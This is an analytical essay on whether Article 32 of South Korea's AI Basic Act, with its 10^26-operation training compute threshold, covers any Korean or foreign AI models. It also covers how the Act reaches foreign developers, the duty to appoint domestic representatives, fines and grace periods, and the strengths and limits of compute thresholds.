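The next generation is harder to rule out by size alone. In the first half of 2026, LG developed K-EXAONE 2.0, SK Telecom developed A.X K2, Upstage developed Solar Open 2, and a smaller company, Motif Technologies, developed Motif 3. The four were competing in a state project to build Korean foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are based. Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델, 美 Epoch AI의 ‘주목할 만한 AI* (2026) reports that all four models are on Epoch AI's list of notable models.

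OhmyNews (2026) names the four models but does not give their sizes. The best available guide comes from the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon. At a parliamentary hearing on 23 October 2026, he put the project's models at 300 billion to 1 trillion parameters, according to 이 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 프런티어 AI 경위 따지자…배경훈 "대통령 지시사항이 아니다*. K-EXAONE and Solar Open 100B are smaller than that, so he was presumably describing the newer models or those still to come.

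A model at the top of his range, with 1 trillion parameters, would use 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train on 20 trillion tokens if all its parameters were active. That passes the threshold, so the ceiling can no longer rule such a model out. If only a tenth of the parameters were active, training would use 1.2 × 10^25 operations, far below the threshold. Without active parameter and token counts for the four models, their size cannot settle whether they qualify. The number of chips available to train them comes much closer to settling it.

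### How far can the state's chips take them?

The project supplies its teams with Nvidia B200 AI chips. OhmyNews reports that this support was 768 chips in the first half of 2026 and that the ministry planned to raise it to about 1,000 in the second half, but it is unclear from the article whether the teams share those chips. Bae clarified at the October hearing that the support was about 1,000 chips per company, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*.

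Suppose each B200 has a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40 per cent of it. A thousand chips then perform 9 × 10^17 operations per second:

10^26 ÷ (9 × 10^17) ≈ 1.11 × 10^8 seconds, or about three and a half years

With 768 chips, reaching the threshold would take more than four and a half years. The teams had half a year for the models that the ministry evaluated in August. In the first six months of 2026, 768 chips running without a break could have performed about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, or 11 per cent of the threshold.

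The conclusion holds under different assumptions about utilisation and number format. At 50 per cent utilisation, a thousand chips would need 2.8 years, and at 30 per cent they would need 4.7. Training with 8-bit numbers would cut the time to about 21 months if utilisation stayed at 40 per cent. No team could spend even 21 months training one model and still compete. The project runs until 2027 with an evaluation every six months, according to Shin & Kim, and a team with nothing new to show risks elimination.

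Because the threshold is cumulative, a team might instead keep training the same model from one stage to the next. If it used all 768 chips in the first half of 2026 and 1,000 from July 2026 to the end of 2027, it would reach about 5.4 × 10^25 operations, just over half the threshold, even if it lost no days to failed runs or experiments. Three teams could reach 10^26 in about 14 months by pooling their chips, but they are competing with each other.

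The main weakness of this calculation is that SK Telecom, LG and Naver are large companies that can buy or rent chips beyond those the state supplies. To reach 10^26 operations in half a year, a company would need about 7,100 B200s at 40 per cent utilisation, more than nine times what the project supplied to each team in early 2026. A private training run of that size is possible, but a company that had completed one would have little reason to compete for a thousand state chips, and it would probably have advertised the result.

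The best Korean model scored 47 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, according to OhmyNews. It trailed the world's leading model by 16 points, down from 19 at the previous evaluation. If the second condition compares a model with the best in the world, a developer could cite that gap to argue that its model is not state-of-the-art. The government would find that argument awkward to accept because it has promoted these models as world-class. Korean developers don't need the argument for now, since their models almost certainly fall outside Article 32 on compute alone.

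### What would larger clusters change?

The state has enough chips to reach 10^26 operations. ZDNet Korea's *[종합] 2조원 규모 국가 GPU 확충 닻 올렸다…'AI 고속도로' 시동* (2026) reports that the government obtained about 13,000 chips through its 2025 programme and began supplying them to companies, universities and research institutes in March 2026. If all of them matched the B200 and trained one model, they would reach that total in about 99 days, but three cloud companies run them for many users.

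A training run needs chips that can exchange results quickly, so the size of a single cluster matters more than the national total. The ministry's March 2026 tender favoured bids with at least one cluster of 2,048 chips. A cluster that size would take about 21 months to reach the Act's compute threshold with B200s, and less with the newer Vera Rubin chips that the tender also favoured.

The table uses the same speed and utilisation throughout. It treats every chip as a B200, which simplifies the pool bought in 2025 and probably underestimates the speed of chips bought later in the decade.

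| Chips | Where the number comes from | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | Foundation model project, early 2026 | 4.6 years |
| 1,000 | The same project, per company, late 2026 | 3.5 years |
| 2,048 | Minimum size of the cluster favoured in the 2026 tender | 21 months |
| 10,000 | Minimum for the planned "frontier AI" project | 129 days |
| 13,000 | All chips from the 2025 programme | 99 days |
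| 260,000 | National target for 2030 | 5 days |

The frontier AI project is the most likely to produce a covered Korean model. Bae told the October hearing that it would provide at least 10,000 chips. The ministry first considered giving the work to the two companies that win the foundation model project. It dropped that plan because moving from 1,000 chips to more than 10,000 could look like favouritism, and it now intends to hold a separate competition and invest in the project as a shareholder. A member of the Assembly estimated that the project would receive about 5 trillion won from the state and 11 trillion from private investors.

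Bae expects the project's models to have between 2 trillion and about 10 trillion parameters. If 5 per cent of the parameters are active and each model is trained on 40 trillion tokens, the smallest would use 2.4 × 10^25 operations, below the Article 32 threshold, and the largest would use 1.2 × 10^26, above it. The ministry could therefore fund the first Korean model that has to report to it. Bae also presented the project as a way to prepare for superintelligence, so the developer would find it hard to argue that the model used old technology or posed no serious risk.

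The ministry has not decided who will own the project. One option is a special-purpose company with public and private shareholders. If that company trained the model and supplied it to others, it would be the developer and would have the Article 32 duties. If it only paid for the chips while one of its shareholders did the training, the shareholder would more naturally count as the developer. The ministry could settle this in the project's contracts before training starts.

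Access to chips should matter much less later in the decade. Asia Today's *‘AI 기본법’부터 ‘예타 폐지’까지…과기부 지난 1년 성과 공개* (2026) reports a plan to secure 260,000 chips by 2030. They will not all be used to train one model, but a twentieth of them would reach 10^26 operations in about 99 days. Asia Today's *정부, AI 3대 메가프로젝트 신속 추진 지원…“국가전략산업 육성* (2026) reports that the government also supports private plans by SK, GS, Naver and others to invest a total of 550 trillion won in gigawatt-scale data centres. If each chip and its share of the cooling and networking takes 2 kilowatts, one gigawatt would run 500,000 chips. Many of those will serve customers rather than train models, but a Korean company that wanted to pass 10^26 could probably do so without waiting for the state.

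### Could a Korean company get there by tuning a foreign model?

A company can also start from an open-weight model, whose parameters others can download. The original training counts towards the total, so the company would only have to do the remaining training needed to reach the threshold.

Meta disclosed that training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A Korean company that trained the model further would have to add 6.2 × 10^25 operations to reach the 10^26 threshold, which would take a thousand B200 GPUs more than two years.

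With 10,000 chips, the same 6.2 × 10^25 operations would take about 80 days. A company with that many chips would save only 49 days over training its own model from scratch, and it would have to accept someone else's design. The companies in the foundation model project have another reason to train their own models, because the ministry set up the project to reduce Korea's dependence on foreign ones, according to Shin & Kim.

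A base model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations would need only another 5 × 10^24 to reach 10^26, or about 64 days on a thousand B200s. Under the draft safety notice, if the base model is already covered, the company tuning it does not acquire the duties.

So tuning by Korean companies matters mainly as a future possibility. The companies closest to it build on the largest open-weight models from China or the United States, whose developers do not always disclose the training compute.

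### What is known about foreign models?

The evidence is much weaker for the foreign models most likely to qualify. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had used about 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 3 and about 5 × 10^26 to train Grok 4. Both figures are well above the Korean threshold, but xAI has not confirmed them.

A rough check shows that the estimate for Grok 3 is realistic. xAI trained the model on its Memphis cluster, which started up in 2024 with 100,000 Nvidia chips of the generation before the B200. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the cluster would have reached 4.6 × 10^26 operations in 133 days. xAI had enough time for this before it released Grok 3 in February 2025, though the check does not prove that the cluster spent 133 days on the model.

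Grok 3 would fall below the threshold only if its true training compute were less than 22 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate. The draft safety notice's exception for operations that made no "substantial contribution" would be of little help, because xAI would have to exclude more than three quarters of that compute.

In 2026, developers of closed models, which customers can use but not download, disclose little about training compute, so any figure for most of their newest models is a guess. A guess based on capability alone is less reliable than an estimate based on the chips used and the training time, because a model more capable than Grok 4 may have been trained with a more efficient method rather than more compute.

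| Model | Training compute | Type of evidence | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Disclosed by the developer | 38% |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | about 4.6 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's estimate | 4.6 times |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | about 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's estimate | 5 times |
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | No figure | Guess | Probably above |

The guess about Mythos Preview is based partly on the Korean government's plans. Anthropic, an American AI company, announced this model in April 2026 and gave only about 40 organisations access because of its hacking abilities. Bae told the October hearing that the frontier AI project should produce a model capable of responding to Mythos. He plans to give the project at least 10,000 chips, which could perform 10^26 operations in about 129 days. If the ministry has judged the task correctly, training a model of that class takes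 roughly the Article 32 threshold of compute or more. Bae also said that resources were only one of several conditions for building such a model, so the plan is weak evidence of exactly how much compute Anthropic used.

### Why did the government find none?

The estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 were public before the ministry's briefing, and both models were on the market. The government either disagreed with the estimates, did not know about them, or thought the models failed one of the other conditions.

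The other conditions can explain part of the gap. Grok 3 was almost a year old in January 2026, and xAI had already released Grok 4. If the second condition compares a model with the best available at the time, Grok 3 may no longer have qualified. That argument is weaker for Grok 4, which was only about six months old. The ministry could also have decided that neither model carried a risk of broad and serious harm, but it does not seem to have published such an assessment. ZDNet Korea quotes an industry source who complained in January that the government had promised to consider several factors without explaining how.

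Ryu's explanation does not fit this account well. If the ministry had looked at Grok 4 and found it harmless or out of date, he could have argued that a model above 10^26 was not necessarily covered. Instead, he described 10^26 as a level that goes with superintelligence and said the leading companies had not reached it. If he meant that they had not used that much compute, Epoch AI's estimates suggest he was wrong.

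The ministry could not be certain because xAI had not disclosed figures it could cite, and an outside estimate is a poor basis for naming a company as subject to legal duties. That would justify saying that the government had not confirmed any covered model, but not telling the public that practically none existed.

The ministry could also have asked developers, who know how much computation they used to train their models. The EU's AI Act requires them to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model reaches 10^25 operations. Those notifications are not public, but a company that has already calculated its total for the Commission could send the same number to the ministry. Even voluntary answers would have given the ministry better evidence than it seems to have had in January.

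The most plausible explanation is that officials wanted to reassure Korean companies and treated the threshold as a sign of superintelligence, without checking it closely against existing models. No Korean developer was near 10^26, but some foreign models had probably passed it. The officials may still have been right that the law covered no model, but only if its other two conditions excluded every model above the threshold.

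### Does Mythos change the answer?

Mythos Preview is a harder case for the official position, because the minister himself has described it as a serious danger. ZDNet Korea reports that Bae wrote in a post on 28 April 2026 that AI was changing the rules of attack and defence in cybersecurity. He cited tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which the model solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking tasks and completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also made by Anthropic.

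These results make it hard to argue that Mythos fails the second or third condition. When Anthropic announced it, Mythos was clearly ahead of other models in an important field, so it was state-of-the-art on almost any reading. An AI that can break into a company network without help could do broad and serious harm, for example by shutting down hospitals. Whether Article 32 covers Mythos therefore depends mainly on its training compute and on whether the Act applies to a model that Anthropic offers to so few organisations.

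Bae's post, as ZDNet Korea reports it, does not mention Article 32. He promised faster repairs of software weaknesses, closer monitoring, and security checks on important infrastructure. He also said the government would consider joining Glasswing, Anthropic's project for sharing the model with defenders. These measures are useful, but the ministry would not learn from them how Anthropic manages the model's risks, which an Article 32 submission should describe.

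It is unclear how much the ministry knows about Mythos first-hand. ZDNet Korea's headline says the government tested Mythos, but in the quoted remarks Bae mentions only checking the cyber abilities of "the latest model" as far as public access allowed. When an Assembly member asked him about access to Mythos at the October hearing, he admitted that Korea had none, according to 이 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 종일 프런티어AI 공방…배경훈 "국가적인 전략자산 차원, 반드시 확보*. The April test was therefore probably of another model or of what Anthropic had made public.

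The lack of access may also explain why Bae did not mention Article 32. If Anthropic does not provide Mythos to anyone in Korea, it may have no duties there for Mythos, however much compute the model used. So Bae's silence is only weak evidence that the ministry had found Mythos did not meet the three conditions.

By August, the government was describing the competition quite differently than it had in January. OhmyNews reports that Ryu, announcing the results of the foundation model project, spoke of a heated race among high-performance models, from Anthropic's Mythos 5 to Kimi K3 by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It is unconfirmed whether the ministry has since repeated or withdrawn its January statement. The ministry could update the statement without naming any company by publishing how many developers have told it that their models exceed 10^26 operations and how many of those claim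 an exemption under the other two conditions.

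## How does the law reach developers outside Korea?

The models most likely to have passed 10^26 operations come from abroad, so for now Article 32 matters only if it applies to foreign developers. *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, an overview by the American think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains that Article 4 extends the law to activities abroad that affect the Korean market or users in Korea. This is true wherever a company trained the model or keeps its servers.

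Eichen describes the test slightly more broadly, as covering foreign systems that "may affect" users in Korea. Neither description includes a minimum number of users or amount of revenue. The Act uses such minimums only to decide which foreign companies need a representative in Korea.

### Four routes into Korea

In the simplest case, an American company offers a consumer chatbot to people in Korea. Those people are users, and Article 4 applies even if the company has no staff there. A company that blocks Korean customers could argue that the Act does not cover it just because a few people get around the block.

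Developers also sell access through a programming interface, or API, which lets another company's software send requests to a model over the internet. If a Korean start-up runs a tutoring service on a foreign model through an API, the start-up is a deployer, so the safety duties stay with the foreign developer. CCIA wants "user" to mean only the person who receives the final product, not a business that builds AI into its own service. The Act would still cover the foreign developer under that definition, because the students would be users.

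A developer may not know that its model has reached Korea. If a Japanese company builds an app on an American model and sells it in Seoul, the model affects Korean users. Article 4 depends on that effect, so the American developer could have Article 32 duties even though it never sought customers in Korea. It could limit this risk by requiring API customers to say where they sell.

The third route is resale, in which a Korean cloud or platform company sells access to a foreign model under its own contract. As an AI business operator, the reseller may have to tell customers that they are using AI, but it does not take on the Article 32 duties. The ministry can easily question the reseller in Seoul, but the reseller probably does not have the training records or test results. The reseller could require the developer, by contract, to file with the ministry.

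Open weights are the hardest case, because a developer that publishes a model's parameters may have no customers, contracts or revenue in Korea. The model still affects the Korean market if Korean companies build products on it. Offering a free download to everyone is also a fairly ordinary way of providing software, which weakens any argument by the developer that it only put a file on the internet and did not "provide" AI to anyone in Korea.

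If that model is covered AI, probably only its foreign developer has Article 32 duties for it. A Korean company that runs the model unchanged did not develop it, and under the draft safety notice, a company does not take on the duties by fine-tuning a model that is already covered.

Article 4 may also leave out people harmed by a model they never used. Suppose a criminal abroad uses an AI agent to shut down a Korean hospital's computers, and the agent's developer offers nothing in Korea. The patients received nothing from the developer, so they are not users. The ministry would have to argue that the attack affected the Korean *market*, which would be easier if the target were a bank. This is a serious limitation for a safety rule, since a cyberattack or an engineered virus can reach countries where the developer has no customers.

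### When does a foreign developer need a representative?

Article 36 applies to foreign operators with no address or place of business in Korea. If such an operator meets any one of four tests in the final decree, it must appoint a domestic representative in writing and report the appointment to the ministry. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, gives the dollar amounts.

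| Test | Threshold | Approximate amount in dollars | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 1 trillion won | $662 million | Previous year |
| Revenue from AI services | 10 billion won | $6.6 million | Previous year |
| Users in Korea | A daily average of 1 million | – | Last three months of the previous year |
| Earlier penalty | A fine for ignoring a suspension or corrective order | – | – |

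Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act* compares the total revenue and user tests to those in Korea's Personal Information Protection Act and describes the AI revenue test as new. The Asia Business Daily reported that the September 2025 draft counted total sales at the headquarters level. A large company therefore cannot avoid the total revenue test by selling little in Korea.

Sources disagree about who the fourth test covers. *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*, from the legal-guide publisher Chambers and Partners, applies it to "AI deployers". Shin & Kim (2026) and Park apply it to any AI business operator. If the test covered only deployers, it would matter little for Article 32.

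According to Shin & Kim, the representative has three tasks: submitting the results required by Article 32, asking the ministry whether a system counts as high-impact AI, and supporting the safety measures for high-impact AI. Cooley adds a fourth, answering government inquiries. Because the two accounts differ, a developer would be wise to include that task in the representative's contract.

A Korean company or law firm can act as a foreign developer's representative in Korea, according to The Asia Business Daily's account of the draft. The representative needs the developer's documents, someone who can explain them and enough time to file them, but does not have to test the model itself.

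If the representative breaks the rules, the law treats the violation as the foreign operator's own, according to *South Korea Trends and Developments* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a chapter by lawyers at the Seoul firm Lee & Ko. For example, if a developer sends its results on time to a law firm acting as its representative, and the firm forgets to submit them, the developer has breached Article 32. It may be able to claim its losses from the law firm, but it cannot avoid responsibility to the ministry by blaming the firm.

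Cooley's description of the representative as "legally responsible" for inquiries and safety reports could suggest otherwise. The rule Ko and colleagues describe is more sensible. Without it, a developer could appoint a small company with no assets and leave it to take the blame, and no careful law firm would accept the appointment.

### Covered AI without a representative

None of the four tests depends on how much compute a company used, so a developer can have covered AI and still not need a representative. This gap matters for new companies. Few established AI companies would be exempt this way, because 10 billion won is a small amount of revenue for a company that can pay for 10^26 operations.

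Suppose Firm E, founded abroad in 2025, spends two years training a model with investors' money. It releases the model on 1 February 2027. The model meets all three conditions, and by March it has 3 million daily users in Korea. Firm E has Article 32 duties, but the tests for a representative use figures from 2026, when it had no revenue and no users. It does not need a representative until 2028, when the ministry can count its 2027 figures.

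Firm E still has to submit its results from abroad during those months, but the ministry has nobody in Korea to call if the documents do not arrive. A non-profit laboratory that gives its model away could remain in this position for years, since it might never have enough revenue and might be unable to count its Korean users.

Conversely, a foreign games company with 2 trillion won in revenue and one small AI feature may need a representative, even though it will never have Article 32 results to submit.

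The EU avoids the gap for general-purpose models by requiring providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative before they place such a model on the EU market, whatever their revenue. Some open-source models are exempt. Korea could add a fifth test that requires any operator of covered AI without a Korean office to appoint a representative. This would cost very little compared with training the model.

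*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, instead proposes removing the revenue and user thresholds and making oversight depend on whether a system is high-impact, for Korean and foreign companies alike. That would relieve the games company, but it would leave Firm E without a representative unless its model was also used in one of the sensitive areas.

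### Which developers have a representative or an office?

No frontier developer is confirmed to have appointed a representative under the AI Basic Act. Son, a reporter for DigitalToday, found that OpenAI has appointed one under the Personal Information Protection Act. That appointment concerns privacy and does not satisfy Article 36 of the AI Basic Act, although nothing obvious would stop OpenAI from using the same representative under both laws.

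Appointments of representatives are easier to check under Korea's privacy law than under the AI Basic Act. Son explains that under the privacy law, a company names its representative in its public privacy policy. Under Article 36 of the AI Basic Act, the company reports the appointment to the ministry, so a developer may have a representative that outsiders do not know about.

Several large developers may not need a domestic representative. Google, Microsoft and Meta have had Korean subsidiaries for years. OpenAI opened an office in Seoul in September 2025, and Anthropic announced plans for one the following month. Epoch AI places xAI's Grok models among those above the threshold, but it is unconfirmed whether xAI has an office in Korea.

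It is less clear whether a subsidiary counts as the foreign company's own place of business. The International Trade Administration considers the requirement to appoint a representative particularly relevant to companies that serve Korea "without a local entity", which suggests that having a subsidiary is enough to avoid it. But The Asia Business Daily gave OpenAI and Google as examples of companies that would have to appoint a representative, and both have Korean entities.

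A Korean subsidiary that only sells advertising or subscriptions may know nothing about how its parent trained a model. If having that subsidiary exempts the parent from Article 36's requirement to appoint a domestic representative, the ministry can contact the subsidiary, but nobody there is responsible for submitting the parent's safety results. The revised privacy law deals with this by requiring a foreign company with a Korean entity to make that entity its representative. The ministry could adopt the same rule.

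### Is a breach of Article 32 punishable?

A developer cannot be fined simply for breaching Article 32. Article 43(1) has three grounds for a fine, according to Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*:

- failing to tell users in advance that a product runs on generative or high-impact AI
- failing to appoint a domestic representative when the law requires one
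- failing to comply with a corrective order

Cooley's list also includes refusals to cooperate with the government, but this one does not. Neither list includes a breach of Article 32. The table of contents from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists only one other article, Article 42, in the Act's chapter on penalties. Article 42 concerns people who leak secrets they learned while serving on the national AI council.

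The ministry must first investigate under Article 40, for example when a developer has submitted nothing. If it finds a breach, Article 40(3) lets it order the developer to stop or correct the violation. It can impose a fine only if the developer ignores the order.

The duties for high-impact AI work in the same way, according to Chambers and Partners' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026). The transparency duty is stricter, because a company can be fined immediately for failing to tell users that its chatbot is AI. A company that never checks whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon first gets an order and a chance to comply.

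Giving developers that chance makes sense because Article 32 is vague, and a company may honestly believe that its model does not meet the second or third condition. The ministry's order would then spell out exactly what it expects. But a developer that knows its model is covered can also wait for the order without penalty, which gives it an incentive to file late.

### How large is the fine?

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $21,000. A company that just meets the test of 1 trillion won in total revenue earns the amount of the fine in 16 minutes, and a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion earns it in about half a minute. For a company with 10 billion won in revenue, the maximum fine is about one day's revenue.

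The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For the developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million, more than 28,000 times the Korean maximum. California's frontier AI law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation.

A foreign developer without a representative could be fined twice. Suppose the ministry fines Firm E for ignoring an order to submit its results. If the fourth test applies to developers, that fine means Firm E must appoint a representative, and the ministry can fine it again if it doesn't. The two fines together come to at most 60 million won, about $42,000.

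The fine alone is therefore too small to deter a frontier developer. The developer would probably worry more about bad publicity, or about trouble with Korean customers who don't want to depend on a supplier that is openly breaking the law.

### Could the ministry stop a foreign service?

Cooley reports that the ministry can order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety. A suspension would be far more serious than the fine for a company with millions of paying customers in Korea. However, the Act's penalty for ignoring a suspension order is the same 30 million won.

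The usefulness of an order also depends on the route by which the AI reaches Korea:

- **Consumer app.** The developer can switch the service off for Korean users.
- **API.** The developer can block Korean customers, but their own products would stop working too.
- **Resale.** The developer can end the reseller's access. The ministry could not easily order the reseller to do so under Article 32, because the duties belong to the developer.
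- **Open weights.** The developer can remove the download, which does nothing about existing copies.

A developer with no staff or property in Korea has less to lose by ignoring the ministry, and may decide to do so. Courts generally don't collect another country's regulatory fines, and the ministry cannot inspect an office in California without American cooperation. The representative makes contact easier but doesn't give the ministry any power over the parent company's computers.

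### Does the grace period cover Article 32?

The ministry has promised a grace period of at least one year from 22 January 2026. Shin & Kim describe it as applying generally to the regulations under the Act and the decree, with no exception for Article 32. It covers investigations, corrective orders and fines. Park and ZDNet Korea mention only investigations and fines, but this makes little difference because an order normally follows an investigation.

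The grace period's exceptions for deaths and serious human rights violations suit rules about harm better than a rule about prevention. Failing to submit a risk assessment does not itself cause a death, so the ministry would normally not investigate a developer for it during the grace period. If the developer's model later contributed to a death, the ministry could investigate and discover the missing assessment, but it would be too late for an assessment to help prevent that death.

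BSA's December 2025 comments proposed a similar but permanent arrangement, in which developers would keep their safety documents and hand them to the ministry only once it began investigating actual harm. This would protect sensitive information and save the ministry from reading reports it may not need. But the ministry would lose its only regular view of a model before an accident, and it would have to obtain a foreign developer's documents from abroad during an emergency. A developer that had written nothing could also try to produce a convincing assessment afterwards.

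The duties still apply during the grace period; only enforcement is postponed. A developer whose AI is already covered and who has submitted nothing by the end of the period will be in breach on that day, and the ministry could then ask for its results. It is less clear whether the ministry would also act on a mistake that a company made in 2026 and has since corrected. The Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025 that the plan was to use guidance and corrective orders before imposing fines, so such a company would probably have little to fear.

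It is unconfirmed whether the ministry has decided to extend the grace period past January 2027. The words "at least" allow it to do so. An extension would have some justification for Article 32, since companies have been waiting for a final safety notice. The ministry could extend the period for incident reports, whose deadlines depend on the notice, and still ask every developer above 10^26 operations for a first submission. A developer can calculate its compute and describe its main risks without the notice.

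### Is the law fair to Korean and foreign companies?

Korean companies worry about *yeok-chabyeol*, or "reverse discrimination", in which a country's rules bind its own firms more tightly than foreign ones. In the week the Act took effect, ZDNet Korea ran a headline calling for no such discrimination against Korean firms. The fear is reasonable for the Act as a whole, because an official can visit a company in Pangyo, Korea's main technology district, and ask why its chatbot has no label, while a foreign competitor without a Korean office may not respond to the ministry.

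Any developer that currently has safety duties under Article 32 is foreign, because no known Korean model comes near the threshold of 10^26 operations. The threshold applies regardless of nationality, but an American company could fairly object that in practice it affects only foreign developers. The Korean government can reasonably reply that California applies the same threshold to developers in its own state.

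ITIF's complaint that Article 36's revenue and user thresholds trigger stricter oversight of foreign companies is weaker. A Korean company already has an address where the ministry can find it, and the representative gives a foreign company the equivalent. The extra burden is the cost of hiring someone to file documents, and the underlying duties are the same for Korean and foreign companies.

American trade groups have a stronger case when they argue that responsibilities are unclear. CCIA argues that the Act and the draft decree use "AI business operator" too broadly and inconsistently, and asks the ministry to separate the duties of those who build AI from those of anyone who puts it into a service. The confusion is worse for foreign developers because their models often reach Korea through several companies. A developer in California has to work out whether its own representative, the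 Korean reseller or the start-up that uses the API should handle a request from the ministry.

However, CCIA was less concerned about Article 32 than about transparency, high-impact AI, impact assessments and procedure, which it lists at the start of its comments as serious problems in the 2025 draft. The most detailed objections to the safety notice come from BSA (2026), whose listed members include American companies and European ones such as SAP and Siemens, but no Korean ones. BSA also takes part in the expert group reviewing the Act, so foreign companies have a direct way to influence the rules without involving their governments.

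The United States and Korea have discussed digital rules in their trade talks. In a November 2025 joint fact sheet, both governments promised that American companies would not face discrimination or unnecessary barriers in Korean laws on digital services. The fact sheet gave network fees and online platform regulation as examples and did not mention the AI Basic Act. The promise is broad enough that American negotiators could cite it against Article 32, but it is unconfirmed whether anyone has.

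The International Trade Administration's published advice to American companies is milder than the trade groups' comments. The agency calls the Korean system flexible and less prescriptive than the EU's, and Korea an attractive market. It advises companies to prepare for the law before they launch a product and expects transparency to be their most immediate problem.

Trade pressure could still affect how the ministry uses its powers. If its first Article 32 order went to an American developer, the company could call it a trade barrier, even though the maximum fine is tiny. The ministry would be in a stronger position if it first sent every developer above the threshold the same letter, asking for its training compute and its view of the other two conditions. The letter would also need to go to the Korean developer of any model from the planned frontier AI project that passes 10^26 operations.

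## Is 10^26 operations a good test, and is it likely to change?

Article 32 uses training compute as a stand-in for danger, which nobody can yet measure directly. As a result, it will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

### Why use compute at all?

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is currently the best measure for picking out the general-purpose models that deserve a regulator's attention. One reason is that developers have to reserve chips months ahead, so they can estimate a model's total compute before training begins, whereas they can test its abilities only once the model exists. Compute is also fairly hard to hide, because training with 10^26 operations produces electricity bills and often a cloud provider's records. Test results are easier to manipulate, since a dishonest developer can run weak tests and report that the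 model failed them.

The link between compute and capability rests on scaling laws, formulas that predict a language model's performance from its size and training data. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this one:

error ≈ 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the error measures how badly the model predicts the next token. No amount of training brings the error below 1.69. If the developer divides its compute well between a larger model and more data, ten times the compute cuts the error above 1.69 by about 30 per cent.

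The curve is smooth, so error does not drop suddenly at 10^26. By this formula, going from 9 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 operations cuts the removable error by only 3 per cent. This is a weak objection to the threshold, because speed limits have the same problem. A stronger objection is that the formula predicts only a model's error on text, so a regulator cannot use it to work out when a model will learn to break into a company network.

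The threshold also spares small firms. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier for Nvidia's B200 chips, 10^26 operations take about 31 million chip-hours. If a chip costs $3 an hour, one training run costs about $93 million, so a company that reaches the threshold can afford to hire people to write a risk assessment.

Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as a first filter that leads to notification and closer examination, and they advise against using it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. Article 32 mostly fits that advice, since the developer's own risk assessment determines the safeguards.

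### Where does the link to danger break?

Hooker (2024), who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, reaches the opposite conclusion in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She calls current thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. By the standard formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train and the Llama model about 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as many.

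ITIF makes the same objection to the Korean law and wants the National Assembly to remove compute from Article 32. Korean companies complained about the opposite error when the Act took effect. One industry source told ZDNet Korea that a model above 10^26 operations is not necessarily dangerous to society.

The Chinese company DeepSeek provided stronger evidence for Hooker's side in January 2025. Its R1 model matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek built R1 on a base model with 37 billion active parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out at 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The further training that produced R1 added comparatively little, so the total was around 3 per cent of the Korean threshold.

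DeepSeek also showed how much distillation can improve a model. It trained an existing model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, and the resulting model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning instead. If each example had 10,000 tokens, one training pass through all of them would take 1.5 × 10^21 operations, or 0.0015 per cent of the threshold.

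Developers can also improve a model after training. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson and colleagues, 2023) examines additions such as tools, better prompts and picking the best of several answers. Most of the additions the researchers could measure helped as much as a fivefold increase in training compute. On that estimate, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with 10^26. A model that "thinks" for longer before answering also uses more compute, but Article 32 counts only computation for learning.

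Even the largest developers do not always use more compute for a better model. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than it used for GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model, because the company focused more on the later stages of training. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more.

Some recent evidence also supports using compute as a test. In August 2026, the Korean models trained on the state's limited supply of chips were well behind the world's leading model. Greater resources still seem to give developers a lead, though Korean developers may also differ from American ones in data and experience.

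Most of Hooker's counterexamples compare an older model with a newer one. Compute remains a fairly good guide among models of the same age that use similar methods. It is a much weaker guide across models from different years, which a law with a fixed threshold has to cover.

### How quickly does a fixed threshold go out of date?

If algorithms become *g* times more efficient each year, the compute needed for a given level of performance after *t* years is:

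10^26 ÷ g^t

If the number of operations needed for a given result falls threefold each year, a result that took 10^26 operations in 2026 would take 10^26 ÷ 3^2, or about 1.1 × 10^25, in 2028. A developer could then match a 2026 model that was exactly at the Korean threshold while staying almost 90 per cent below that threshold.

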